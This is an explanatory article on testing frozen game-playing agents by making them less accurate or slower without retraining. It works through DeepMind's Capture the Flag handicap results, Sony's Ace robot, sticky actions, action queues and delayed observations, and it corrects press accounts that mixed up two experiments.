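# Handicapping a trained agent to find out which capability wins its games

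## What does it mean to handicap a trained agent, and what question does it answer?

Handicapping a trained agent means making a game-playing program less accurate or slower by a known amount after it has finished learning, without changing its neural network. A researcher then counts how often the program still wins to find out which abilities its wins depend on.

A win rate alone doesn't show which capability won the games. A machine that beats people at a fast game may have planned better, aimed better or pressed the buttons sooner. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019) reports that DeepMind wanted to be sure its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, was "out-thinking and not just out-clicking" its opponents. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) traces this concern back to the 1990s, when one analyst praised the backgammon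 program TD-Gammon as "smart" by contrast with "dumb" chess programs that merely calculated faster than people.

Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, has revived the argument. In *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), Sony AI president Michael Spranger says a superhuman table tennis machine is easy to build if it only has to hit the ball back too fast for anyone to return. Sony wanted Ace to win through decisions, tactics and, "to some extent", skill. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, was less impressed, citing the robot's all-seeing cameras and "sledgehammer techniques".

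Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the robot's total delay, from seeing to acting, as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite human players. Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, says there that most of the robot's learning is at the level of skill (how to move the joints and produce spin) and that its tactics and strategy could improve. But this evidence doesn't show how many matches Ace would win with slower vision. To find out, somebody would have to slow its vision and play the matches again.

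### What "without retraining" leaves alone

An agent is a program that receives observations and returns actions, and its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on those observations. The best-known early case is *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), whose agent played a version of the shooter Quake III in which teams capture each other's flags. A neural network received the pixels of the agent's own view and, at each step, assigned a probability to each of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and firing. The program then drew one combination according to those probabilities.

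Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. DeepMind's researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters over many games so that actions followed by reward become more likely. Once training stops, the parameters no longer change, so the policy is a fixed rule that gives the same probabilities for the same history of observations.

"Without retraining" means only that nobody updates the agent's parameters once the handicap is in place. Such an agent is called frozen, but it can still respond to events. The Capture the Flag network carried a memory from one step to the next, so an agent could behave differently after a run of misses than after a run of hits. The handicap changes only what goes into the network or what comes out of it, so the agent keeps everything it learned about routes, flags and teammates.

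The handicap does change how the game unfolds. An agent that misses more often spends longer in unfinished fights, and its fixed rule then has to deal with situations that may have been rare in training. Retraining would give it a chance to learn better responses to them.

### Winning, accuracy and time

Win probability is the chance that an agent, or its team, wins a game against a stated opponent under stated conditions. Jaderberg and colleagues define it for a given set of players on a given map, as an average over games that counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0 and breaks ties at random. An agent's win probability therefore depends on the opponent and the map, and may well be different against a scripted bot than against a strong human pair.

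Researchers can only estimate an agent's win rate by having it play games, and the estimates are less precise than they look. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026), a study of fighting-game agents, reports win percentages over 100 games with 95% confidence intervals calculated by a standard method (Agresti–Coull). For an agent that won 90 games out of 100, the same method gives a range of about 82% to 95%. If a handicap lowered that agent's win rate by three or four percentage points, the drop could easily go undetected in a test of that size.

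Many studies turn win rates into Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength that comes from chess. The difference between two players' ratings, *d*, gives the expected result:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the player with the lead *d* wins. Equal ratings give 50%. To go the other way, from a win rate to a lead, the formula becomes

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}$$

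A player who wins 90% of games has odds of 9 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 9 is about 0.954, so the lead is about 382 points.

Converting win rates to Elo matters for handicaps because the same drop in win rate means a larger loss of Elo when the win rate is near 100%. An agent that drops from 54% to 50% loses about 28 points, while one that drops from 99% to 95% loses about 287. For team games, Jaderberg and colleagues also assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. When two copies of one agent play two copies of another, the gap between the teams is therefore twice the gap between the agents, so a lead of about 191 points per agent is enough for the team to win 90% of the time.

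Accuracy is the share of an agent's attempts at an action, such as shots, that succeed. Latency is the delay between an observation and the agent's output, whether computation causes it or the experimenter adds it. Response time is the measured time from when an event becomes visible to when the agent acts on it. It includes latency and any turning, aiming or waiting before the action.

Reaction time is also hard to measure. Jaderberg and colleagues could not measure it directly in a full game, so they used stand-ins, such as the time between an opponent first coming into view and the player's attempt to tag (shoot) that opponent. They warned that the first part of this interval, before the opponent is near the centre of the view, may partly reflect how players move and which way they are already facing. For example, a player who habitually watches the doorway an opponent comes through will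 look quick by this measure.

Latency varies greatly between kinds of agent. Ace's is measured in milliseconds. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) trained a game-playing model under a simulated delay of 3 seconds, then tested it on games that kept running while it responded. The delay in those tests was the real time each request took, with a minimum of 3 seconds. The game advances in steps of a fifth of a second, so at least 15 steps pass between the picture and the reply.

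### Three experiments that are easy to confuse

A researcher who suspects that an agent wins because it is accurate or fast can investigate this in at least three ways. All three appear in the Capture the Flag study, and they answer different questions.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or weakens one part of a system to see what depends on it. The most familiar form in machine learning removes a component before training. DeepMind's researchers trained a version of their agent without its "temporal hierarchy", which lets the network work on a slow and a fast time scale at once, along with several simpler designs. The full agent was the strongest, and the simplest design, rewarded only for the result of the game, learned nothing.

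Training an agent without a component shows whether that component helps the agent become good. It is weaker evidence about what the finished agent relies on, since training may have found a way around the gap. A component may also be vital during learning but unnecessary afterwards, as a reward signal is in many designs. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* also applies its changes during training. It compares agents trained under different rules for how long each action lasts, so each agent could adapt to its own timing. An agent trained with the change in place, whether from scratch or by further training, is a retrained agent.

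To handicap a frozen agent, a researcher impairs one of its abilities at test time, after training has ended. Jaderberg and colleagues reduced their agents' firing accuracy by varying amounts and recorded how often the agents still beat a team of scripted bots. The same network plays with and without the impairment, so a difference in win probability too large to be chance must come from the impairment. The experiment is an intervention and can support a causal claim, because the researcher sets the accuracy instead of comparing agents that already differ in it.

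The claim applies only to this agent, under this handicap, against this opponent. It also covers everything the researcher changed, which may be more than the name of the handicap suggests. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) ran the same language models on games that either paused while the model was computing or kept going. The instructions, random seeds and legal actions stayed the same, but the clock information shown to the model changed along with the pace, so the effect is that of both changes combined. The effect was large. With the games paused, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol outscored a rival model called Jev in five of the six game types. With the clock running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51, so a test with the games paused would have picked the wrong model for live play.

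Researchers also slow agents down to make matches against people fair. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes adding an average delay of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of the game's professional players, so that the program would have no advantage over them. A diagnostic handicap can use the same method, but it compares an agent with an unimpaired version of itself. The delay therefore doesn't need to match human reaction time, and 50 milliseconds or half a second may be just as informative.

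The easiest method is to leave the agent unchanged and check whether a measure of skill, such as response time, tracks its results. Jaderberg and colleagues found that their stronger agents generally responded faster than their weaker ones. This correlation doesn't show that speed won the games, because agents that have trained for longer may be faster and also know more about where flags and opponents tend to be. Among human players, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in response time between the strong and the average. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) credited that program's wins over professionals to better decisions, based on measured click rates and delays and a comparison of newly trained agents. It reported no test of a slowed-down copy of the agent that had won.

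Ace shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret when a system improves over time. In April 2025 it could not outplay professionals. Between February and April 2026, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), it won matches against seven ranked professionals. By then, the engineers had roughly doubled the number of weights in the policy network, trained it on harder shots, added a reward for moving into position early, fitted stronger motors and cut the latency of ball detection from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. Any one of these changes, or several together, might explain the improvement. Sony AI calls the faster detection particularly important at professional pace, which is plausible, but the match results cannot confirm it. Adding the 1.5 milliseconds back to the new robot's ball detection, and changing nothing else, would begin to test the claim.

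### The basic inference

If an agent still wins as often after a diagnostic handicap reduces one of its capabilities, its wins did not depend on the part that was removed.

A handicap tests only the part of a capability that it removes. Suppose an agent hits with 80% of its shots and wins nine games in ten. If a researcher lowers its accuracy to 50% and it still wins nine in ten, the accuracy between 50% and 80% was surplus, at least against that opponent. Aim may still matter in the game, because an agent that could not hit anything might well lose every time. The result also doesn't show that planning won the games, only that something other than the surplus accuracy was enough.

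Suppose instead that the win rate falls to four in ten. The agent, as trained, did need its accuracy. But because it learned to play with good aim, it may have picked up habits that only make sense with that skill, like starting fights it could expect to finish quickly. A version trained with the handicap might avoid those fights and win more often. So if a frozen agent keeps winning, that is fairly good evidence that the lost capability was dispensable, but if it starts losing, we can't tell whether the game requires that capability or only this agent's way of playing does.

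## What happened when the Capture the Flag agents were made less accurate and slower?

When DeepMind's researchers cut the accuracy of their Capture the Flag agents from 80% to 40%, the agents' win probability against a team of mid-level bots fell from 100% to 90%. Making the agents slower to land a tag didn't lower their win probability until their average response time had nearly doubled, at which point the probability fell to 85%. So most of the wins against these bots didn't depend on the accuracy and speed that the agents had lost. It is much less clear whether the same holds against better opponents or at a person's reaction speed.

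### The game and the gap between agents and people

Two teams play for five minutes, and the team with more flag captures wins. To score, a player runs to the opposing base, touches the flag there, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in its place. Players tag opponents with a disc gadget that works like the railgun in Quake III. A player who is tagged out drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay. If a defender touches the dropped flag, it goes straight home, but an attacker can pick it up and keep going.

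Good tagging therefore helps a team defend and score, because a team can't score while its own flag is missing. But the players also spend a lot of the game finding their way around, which on the indoor maps means running through a maze of rooms and corridors they haven't seen before.

The agents built by Jaderberg and colleagues received an 84-by-84-pixel image 15 times a second and chose an action each time. They therefore made a decision about every 67 milliseconds, or 4,500 in a game. In a tournament with 40 people who had experience of first-person games, teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents.

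That margin could have come from better play or simply from better shooting, so the researchers compared how people and agents tagged.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Average time to first tag attempt | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time to successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of tags from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

Both times start when an opponent first appears and cover only opponents within 1.5 map units, so they provide little information about how quickly anyone reacts to more distant opponents.

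The agents' average time to a successful tag is shorter than their average time to a first attempt, probably because the two averages cover different encounters. An encounter in which the agent fires but never hits counts only towards the average time to a first attempt. If agents tend to be slower to fire in those encounters, leaving them out lowers the average time to a successful tag. This problem becomes much more serious when an experimenter takes away some of the agents' successful tags.

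Part of the gap between the agents' 80% accuracy and people's 48% probably reflects which shots people tried. People landed far more of their tags at long range, where shots are easier to miss. Jaderberg and colleagues think people may have tagged from farther away because they had a sharper picture and finer control. An agent held to 48% at every distance could therefore be a worse shot at close range than the average participant.

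### How the researchers took tags away

The researchers chose a share, *p*, and threw away that share of the agents' tags at random while the agents played on as usual.

The two tests worked slightly differently. In the accuracy test, the researchers discarded tag events, so the agent fired and hit but the hit didn't count, which lowered its accuracy. In the delay test, they discarded tag actions, so the agent's command to fire had no effect and it had to try again. They then recorded how long the agent took on average to land a successful tag at each value of *p*. The response time in this test was therefore measured afterwards rather than set directly.

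In both tests, the agents played against a team of Bot 3 bots on indoor maps. These bots are scripted players that come with Quake III, and Bot 3 is the middle of the five levels DeepMind configured. The bots can read the map layout and the full state of the game, which gives them an advantage over any agent that works from pixels. But Bot 3's aiming skill is only 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its reaction-time setting is 3.0, compared with 0 for the strongest bot and 5.0 for the weakest.

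### What happened to the win rate

The agents' win probability fell with their accuracy, to 90% at 40% accuracy. Jaderberg and colleagues call this change significant. At accuracies close to the human level of 48%, the agents still won more often than people did.

In the delay test, average response times of up to 375 milliseconds made no difference to the win rate. At 448 milliseconds, it fell to 85%. An 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, so even the slowest version reported was well ahead of the bots. The agents may have lost some strength at the shorter response times too, but they started out winning practically every game, so the loss might not have shown in the win rate.

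The researchers don't say how many games they played at each setting. If it was only 100, the difference between 85% and 90% could easily be due to chance. They may well have played many more. For a separate analysis of behaviour, they recorded 1,000 games against Bot 3 for each agent. With that many, the uncertainty around 85% would be about two percentage points either way.

The comparison with people is based on less evidence. Each of the 40 participants played two games against Bot 3 before the main matches, and the human win rate probably comes from those games. There were at most 80 of them, and fewer if people played in pairs, so the estimate could easily be off by five points or more. The players had also only just been introduced to DeepMind's version of the game.

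At human accuracy the agents won more often than people, but the average difference in flag captures was about the same, a qualification that the preprint's main text omits. This is possible because a win by one flag counts as much as a win by ten. Suppose one pair wins every game by two flags, while another wins half its games by six and loses the other half by two. Both have an average lead of two flags, but the first wins twice as often. The human participants varied a lot in skill, so their results against the bots may have been spread out in this way.

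The agents look less impressive when measured by flag margin. Judged only by their average lead over Bot 3, the agents at human accuracy have no clear advantage over people. The main text reports only the win rate and concludes that accuracy is "only one factor" in the agents' performance. That conclusion is probably right, but it would be a mistake to treat aim as a minor detail.

Better support comes from fetch, a version of the game with no opponents to tag, in which a team collects as many flags as it can. The researchers had pairs of agents play fetch without ever having trained on it. Over ten thousand matches, the full agent's team scored 37 flags per match on average, and a team of bots scored 14, whatever the bots' level. Accuracy can't explain any of this difference, so the agents were much better than the bots at getting around the map and sharing the work. This helps explain how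 they could lose half their hits and still beat Bot 3 nine times out of ten.

Two professional games testers played as a team on a single complicated map against two agents whose speed and accuracy had not been reduced. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently by working out the routes the agents usually took, drawing maps and coordinating their runs to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

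These figures can't be compared with the win rates from the tournament, because the handicapped agents faced only Bot 3, while the tournament mixed people and agents as teammates and opponents. Alphr's *Google DeepMind’s AI is becoming adept at team eSports* gives the tournament win rates as 74% for the agents, 52% for strong human players and 43% for average ones. The 90% win rate for an agent with its aim spoiled therefore doesn't show that it played better than the intact agents in the tournament.

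### How many tags did the agents lose?

Jaderberg and colleagues report accuracies and response times, but not the value of *p* that produced each one. A simple model, which is not DeepMind's, gives a rough idea of those values.

Accuracy is the easy part. The agents normally hit with 80% of their attempts, and a share *p* of those hits disappears:

$$A(p) = 0.8\,(1-p)$$

Human accuracy of 48% needs *p* = 0.4, and the lowest reported accuracy of 40% needs *p* = 0.5.

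For the delay, assume that the agent tries again at its next decision, 67 milliseconds later, each time it loses a tag. A tag gets through with probability 1 − *p*, so the agent loses an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) tags before one counts. The mean added wait in milliseconds is

$$W(p) = 67 \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The unimpaired agents took 233 milliseconds to land a tag. Slowing them to 375 milliseconds adds 142 and requires a *p* of about 0.68, while slowing them to 448 adds 215 and requires about 0.76. If the agents' ordinary misses also take up a step, the added wait is a quarter longer at any given *p*, and the required values fall to about 0.63 and 0.72.

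The table puts both formulas side by side, with the win rates that the researchers reported.

| Share discarded, *p* | Accuracy in the model | Response time in the model | Reported win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 233 ms | 100% |
| 0.40 | 48% | 278 ms | above the human win rate (accuracy test) |
| 0.50 | 40% | 300 ms | 90% (accuracy test) |
| 0.68 | 26% | 375 ms | unchanged (delay test) |
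| 0.76 | 19% | 448 ms | 85% (delay test) |
| 0.86 | 12% | 627 ms | none |

The agent did ten percentage points worse in the accuracy test, where it lost half of its tags, but no worse in the delay test, where it lost about two thirds of them. If both tests affected the agent in the same way, the larger loss of tags should have hurt it more.

One possible explanation is that the agents didn't retry at every step. After a failed tag, an agent might need to turn back towards a moving opponent before firing again. If it retried every 200 milliseconds instead of every 67, response times of 375 and 448 milliseconds would correspond to *p* of only about 0.42 and 0.52. The matching accuracies would be 47% and 39%, and the two tests would be fairly consistent.

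The difference between tag events and tag actions could also explain the mismatch. In the accuracy test the gadget really fires. If it then needs time to recharge, as the railgun does in Quake III, the agent has to wait far longer than 67 milliseconds after a lost hit before it can shoot again. In the delay test the command to fire is discarded, so the gadget may still be ready at the next step. The same *p* would then be a much heavier handicap in the accuracy test. The published numbers aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct, and part of the mismatch could be due to chance.

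### Why the two curves don't separate aim from speed

The accuracy and delay results don't separately measure how much aim and speed matter, because losing tags makes an agent less accurate and slower at the same time.

In the accuracy test at 48%, an agent needs about 2.1 attempts on average to land a tag, compared with 1.25 at 80%. The extra attempts take time, during which the opponent can shoot back, run off or get closer to home with the flag. The drop in win probability therefore includes the effect of this delay, which could account for most of the drop.

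The delay test has the same problem in reverse. It slows the agent only by making most of its attempts to fire fail, which an opponent would find hard to distinguish from bad aim. To isolate speed, the researchers would have had to delay every tag by a fixed time without changing how often tags hit. Isolating accuracy is harder, because shots would have to miss without losing the agent any time, and in a real fight a miss always takes time.

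The delay also differed from human slowness because it affected only tagging, and only some of the tags. A person who reacts late is also late to turn, dodge and notice that a flag has dropped, but the handicapped agent still saw each new image at once and could move and aim as quickly as before. In the model, with *p* at 0.68, about a third of tags go through with no added wait, while one in ten waits 400 milliseconds or longer. The average of 375 milliseconds therefore combines many instant tags with a few very slow ones.

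This may help to explain why the win rate held steady up to 375 milliseconds and then dropped within the next 73 milliseconds, little more than one decision step. In the model, the share of tags that take two thirds of a second or more rises from about 2% to about 7% over that interval. If games are decided by the few occasions when an opponent gets away, the average response time is a poor predictor of the drop in win rate.

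Even the slowest agents reported were faster than people, landing a tag in 448 milliseconds, 179 less than the human average of 627. The handicap had closed a little over half of the original 394-millisecond gap. The agents' win rate was already falling at the slowest speed tested, but the test doesn't show how often they would win at human speed.

In the simple model, a *p* of about 0.86 should have been enough to reach 627 milliseconds. But Jaderberg and colleagues found that raising *p* above 0.9 no longer changed the response time, and they give this as a limitation of the method. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that the average includes only encounters that end in a successful tag. When an agent loses nearly all its tags, most opponents escape before it lands one, so the average covers only the encounters where it happened to land a tag early.

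Suppose an opponent stays within reach for one second, or 15 decisions, and then gets away. With *p* at 0.9, the formula for *W* gives an added wait of 600 milliseconds, but the average over successful encounters, those that end in a tag, is about 340. With *p* at 0.99, the formula gives 6.6 seconds, but the average over successful encounters is still only about 450 milliseconds. This increase in *p* cuts the share of encounters that end in a tag from 79% to 14%, yet barely changes the agent's measured response time. However many tags the experimenter discards, the average added wait over successful encounters in this example can't exceed 467 milliseconds.

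The same effect must be present to some degree at lower values of *p*. The agents recorded at 448 milliseconds had probably lost more fighting ability than that number indicates, because it leaves out the opponents they failed to tag. Their 85% win rate is therefore more impressive as a sign of what they could do without tagging, but the 448-millisecond figure is harder to interpret. The human average also leaves out failed encounters, and with an accuracy of 48%, people may have had many of them.

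The researchers add that all these values are only lower bounds on what the agents could achieve, since the agents had no chance to adapt.

### How press reports mixed up two experiments

DeepMind later trained new agents with a 267-millisecond lag built in from the start. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues' *Capture the Flag* (2019) describes this as "a further study", separate from the test in which they impaired agents that had already finished training. The two descriptions are side by side in the same paragraph, and several reporters conflated the experiments when *Science* published the research in May 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

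In *AI doesn't just beat humans in Quake III, it's more cooperative, too*, Mayersen writes that the researchers slowed the agents by 267 milliseconds for the tournament and reduced their accuracy, with very little effect on the results. He takes this to mean that the agents are "just simply smarter than us". But the accuracy test was against Bot 3, not people, and the agents in it didn't have the 267-millisecond lag. The slowest of them also lost about 15 percentage points, which is not a negligible drop.

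The tournament in which human pairs captured 16 fewer flags than agent pairs can't have used agents with the 267-millisecond delay, because Jaderberg and colleagues had already reported that margin in the 2018 preprint, for agents that tagged successfully in 233 milliseconds. Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, and PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* both mistakenly place the delay in that 40-player tournament. Game Developer also mistakenly credits the 16-flag margin to agents whose inputs DeepMind had slowed to human levels.

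The preprint reports no games between people and the handicapped agents. It compares them only through their separate results against the same bots. The mix-up in these articles makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a reader would think that DeepMind gave its tournament winners human reactions and aim, and that they still beat people by the same margin.

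## How can accuracy and response time be reduced without touching the trained network?

An experimenter can handicap a frozen agent by putting a small program between it and the game. The program can make the network's actions less accurate, delay them, or delay the observations the network receives. The experimenter can also leave the actions and observations unchanged and run the game faster.

Each of these handicaps has side effects. Discarding tags in Capture the Flag, for example, made the agents slower as well as less accurate. Side effects matter most for speed. Two handicaps that each add a second of delay can leave one agent acting six times as often as the other.

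### Making an agent less accurate

The most direct way to reduce an agent's accuracy is to add random error to its aim. Each time the agent fires, the program draws a random angle from a bell curve centred on zero and turns the shot by that much. The experimenter sets the spread of the curve, but the resulting accuracy also depends on how big the target looks. If the opponent is one metre wide, the spread (standard deviation) is 2.9 degrees and only sideways misses count, an otherwise perfectly aimed shot hits 95% of the time from 5 metres, 68% from 10 metres and 38% from 20. Aim noise therefore has little effect on an agent that fights at close range, as the Capture the Flag agents did, whereas discarding hits at random removes the same share of hits at every distance.

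Where the noise is added also matters. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shooting game for testing AI models that work with both images and text. Agents aim by rotating the camera until a crosshair in the middle of the screen is over the target. Noise in the rotation would shake everything the agent sees and could send it walking the wrong way. The game also accepts only "left", "right" or "none" as a sideways rotation, so there is no way to add a small error. Changing the shot's direction inside the game, after the agent has fired, avoids both problems.

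Random substitution works even in games without shooting. At each step, the program has a probability ε, set by the experimenter, of replacing the agent's action with one drawn at random from the legal actions. At 15 decisions a second, an ε of 0.1 produces 1.5 random actions a second on average. In Capture the Flag, most of these would disturb the agent's walking and turning as well as its firing, so an experimenter interested only in aim should randomise only the firing part of the action.

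The damage also depends on how much a single wrong action matters in the game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a study of how researchers test agents on Atari games, gives the example of Q\*bert, whose hero dies if he jumps off the edge of the pyramid. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to cross a narrow path where a quarter of random actions are fatal. With ε at only 0.05, it has a 47% chance of dying on the way, however well it plays. The same ε might hardly matter in an open field.

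Machado and colleagues recommend a gentler method called sticky actions. At each step, the game carries out the agent's new action with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise repeats the action it carried out last. They set the stickiness, *s*, to 0.25. If the agent keeps asking for the same new action, the chance that the old one is repeated exactly *k* times first is

$$P(k) = s^k(1-s)$$

Machado and colleagues print this with *s* and 1 − *s* swapped, which would delay three in four new actions instead of one in four. The average delay is *s*/(1 − *s*) steps, or a third of a step at their setting. Atari games run at 60 frames a second and the rule applies to every frame, so the average delay is under 6 milliseconds. In Capture the Flag, where a step lasts 67 milliseconds, the same *s* would add about 22 milliseconds on average.

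Sticky actions affect both accuracy and timing. An agent turning towards an opponent may turn for one step too many and overshoot, or it may fire a step late. But it can still try to switch actions at any step, whereas with a random delay the old action would continue until the delay ran out. For example, if Q\*bert's last hop is about to carry him over the edge, the agent can switch to doing nothing before he lands, and the switch will probably take effect in time.

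Sticky actions were meant to catch agents that memorise. Atari games used to play out identically every time in this test system, so a program could score well by repeating a lucky sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues tested one such program, the Brute, and its average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308 when they made actions sticky. The score of DQN, a well-known learning agent, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Both programs had learned with sticky actions on, so these results don't show how a frozen agent would respond. An experimenter could use sticky actions as a diagnostic handicap by training the agent without them and switching them on afterwards. A large drop might then mean that the agent relied on exact sequences rather than good aim.

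Changing an agent's actions raises a further problem if its network has a memory. The Capture the Flag network of Jaderberg and colleagues receives its previous action as an input at every step. If the program replaces "turn left" with "jump", the experimenter has to choose which action to feed back to the network. Reporting "turn left" gives the network a false record of what happened, while reporting "jump" gives it an action it might never have chosen in that situation. Either choice is defensible, but it is part of the handicap and belongs in the write-up.

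### Making an agent slower

The standard way to delay actions by a fixed amount is a queue. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) used one for agents that played the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. At each step, the agent's new action joins the back of the queue, and the game carries out the action at the front. With *d* actions in the queue, every action happens exactly *d* steps late.

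The length of a step depends on how often the agent acts. Melee runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent that acts on every third frame has steps of 50 milliseconds, and a queue of four adds 200 milliseconds. Skipping frames also adds a little delay, because an event may happen just after the agent has looked. Firoiu and colleagues put this extra delay at (*f* − 1)/2 frames on average for an agent that acts every *f* frames. Their slowest agent in matches against a professional acted every two frames with a queue of seven, for a total delay of 14.5 frames, or about 242 milliseconds.

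Firoiu and colleagues also gave their agents the contents of the queue as an input, so that the agents could account for actions they had already chosen but not yet carried out. A frozen agent trained without a queue has no such input. If it presses the button in response to an opponent and observes no effect on the next step, it may well press again.

Delaying the observations instead of queuing the actions gives the agent the same information for each action. The program stores each picture and gives the network the one from *k* steps ago, and the network's action takes effect immediately. With a delay of five steps, an action that takes effect at step 100 is based on a picture from step 95 under either method. The agent chooses that action at step 95 if actions are queued and at step 100 if pictures are delayed, but in both cases it could remember all its own choices up to the one for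 step 99.

Sintes, Bušić and Zhu proved in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the two delays lead to the same distribution of games for teams of cooperating agents. Earlier work had shown a weaker equivalence for single agents. The delays also add up, according to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), so showing an agent pictures that are two steps old and queuing its actions for three steps makes a total delay of five steps.

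The proof has conditions that are easy to break by accident, and one is that the start of the game must match in both cases. A queue needs actions in it before the agent has chosen any, while an agent with delayed pictures has to act for the first few steps without a current view. Sintes and colleagues solve this by having the agent choose its first actions from the same starting information in both cases. The opening steps hardly matter in a five-minute game, but they could in a short fighting round.

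The experimenter also has to delay every input the network receives from the game. The Capture the Flag network receives its latest reward along with the picture. If only the picture is delayed, the reward for a successful tag arrives before the picture showing the tag, and the delay is no longer equivalent to a queue. Deliberately delaying only some inputs could still be useful, for instance to test whether late information about opponents matters more than late information about the agent's own ammunition.

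To cap an agent's actions per minute, the program blocks new actions for a set interval after each one. Firoiu and colleagues note that top professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute even in StarCraft, whereas an agent that acts on every second frame makes 1,800. A cap of 400 allows one action every 150 milliseconds. It also slows the agent's reactions, because an event can occur at any point between allowed actions. If the allowed moments come at regular intervals, the added delay averages 75 milliseconds.

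The figure of 1,800 counts every decision, including those that only repeat the last one. An agent that holds a button for a second is therefore counted as acting 30 times, while a player who does the same has acted once. A fairer cap would count changes of action instead of network outputs.

The safer way to enforce the cap is to keep running the network at every step and block its surplus actions. Running the network less often would change more than the action rate. The Capture the Flag network has a slow part that updates once every 5 to 20 steps, depending on the agent. If the experimenter doubled the length of a step, this part would update half as often in game time, and opponents would seem to move twice as fast from one picture to the next.

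Researchers can also slow an agent down by speeding up the game. *The World Won't Wait* tested models on its collection of games, RealtimeBench, at 1, 1.5 and 2 times the normal live speed, with the same game physics. In its version of Snake, the snake moves every 667 milliseconds at normal speed. Jev, the faster of the two models in that comparison, typically replied in 330 milliseconds, about half the time between moves. At double speed the snake moves every 333 milliseconds, so the same reply takes nearly all the time between moves.

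The experimenter can speed up the game clock, which lengthens the agent's delay in game time and reduces the number of actions it can take per second of game time. Scripted opponents keep the same reactions in game time, so the agent becomes slower relative to them. An opponent that is also a language model gets the same handicap, and a human opponent would find the game harder too. The method has no effect if the game pauses while the agent computes. The experimenter also partly chooses what counts as normal speed. In the live condition of RealtimeBench, for example, the running game Temple is played at only 30% to 70% of its original speed.

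### Why a queue and a wait are different handicaps

The simplest way to delay an agent's responses is to have the program hold each chosen action for a set time before passing it on. If the agent can't start its next decision until the last action has gone through, as is usual for language models in these tests, the delay also makes it act less often.

The table shows what happens if an experimenter adds 1,000 milliseconds of delay to an agent that takes 200 milliseconds to decide and starts deciding again as soon as its action is in the game. The experimenter adds the delay with either a queue of five 200-millisecond steps or a wait. Each action stays in force until another replaces it.

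| | No handicap | Queue | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks at the game at (ms) | 0, 200, 400 | 0, 200, 400 | 0, 1,200, 2,400 |
| These actions take effect at (ms) | 200, 400, 600 | 1,200, 1,400, 1,600 | 1,200, 2,400, 3,600 |
| Actions per minute | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Age of the information when an action takes effect | 200 ms | 1,200 ms | 1,200 ms |
| Age just before the next action replaces it | 400 ms | 1,400 ms | 2,400 ms |
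| Average time from an event to a response | 300 ms | 1,300 ms | 1,800 ms |

Both handicapped agents act on information that is 1,200 milliseconds old, but the agent with the queue corrects its course five times a second, while the agent with the wait does so less than once a second.

Say an opponent appears at 250 milliseconds. The agent with the queue sees the opponent at 400 and responds at 1,600. The agent with the wait is still busy with what it saw at 0, so it doesn't look again until 1,200 and responds at 2,400. On average, the wait of 1,000 milliseconds slows responses by 1,500, because the agent also looks less often.

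In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) compare an agent with an ideal one that makes the best choice at every step of the game. They split the shortfall into losses from learning, inaction (acting too rarely) and delay (acting too late). A frozen agent doesn't learn, so only the losses from inaction and delay remain.

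The loss from inaction depends on the time between the agent's actions, *I*, and the length of a game step, *M*. For each decision, the number of steps that go by without a fresh action is

$$\frac{I - M}{M}$$

If the game in the example moves every 200 milliseconds, this comes to 0 with the queue and 5 with the wait.

The loss from delay depends on how unpredictable the game is. Take the situation in which the next state is hardest to guess, and let *p* be the probability of the likeliest next state there. In the worst case, the loss per decision grows with

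$$1 - p^k$$

where *k* is the number of steps between observation and action. With *p* at 0.9, a delay of one step gives 10%, and a delay of six gives 47%, for the queue and the wait alike. These expressions describe how losses grow in the worst case and can't be used to forecast a score.

In a fully predictable game, *p* is 1 and in principle the delay doesn't hurt performance, because an agent could work out where everything will be by the time it acts. But a frozen agent that trained without a delay has never had to do this, so it may play much worse even in a game with no randomness.

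Riemer and colleagues also show that an agent can act often even when each decision is slow. They run several copies of a network with staggered starts. If each decision takes 1,200 milliseconds, six copies started 200 milliseconds apart deliver 300 actions a minute, the same rate as in the queue. If all six started together, their answers would arrive together and five would be wasted.

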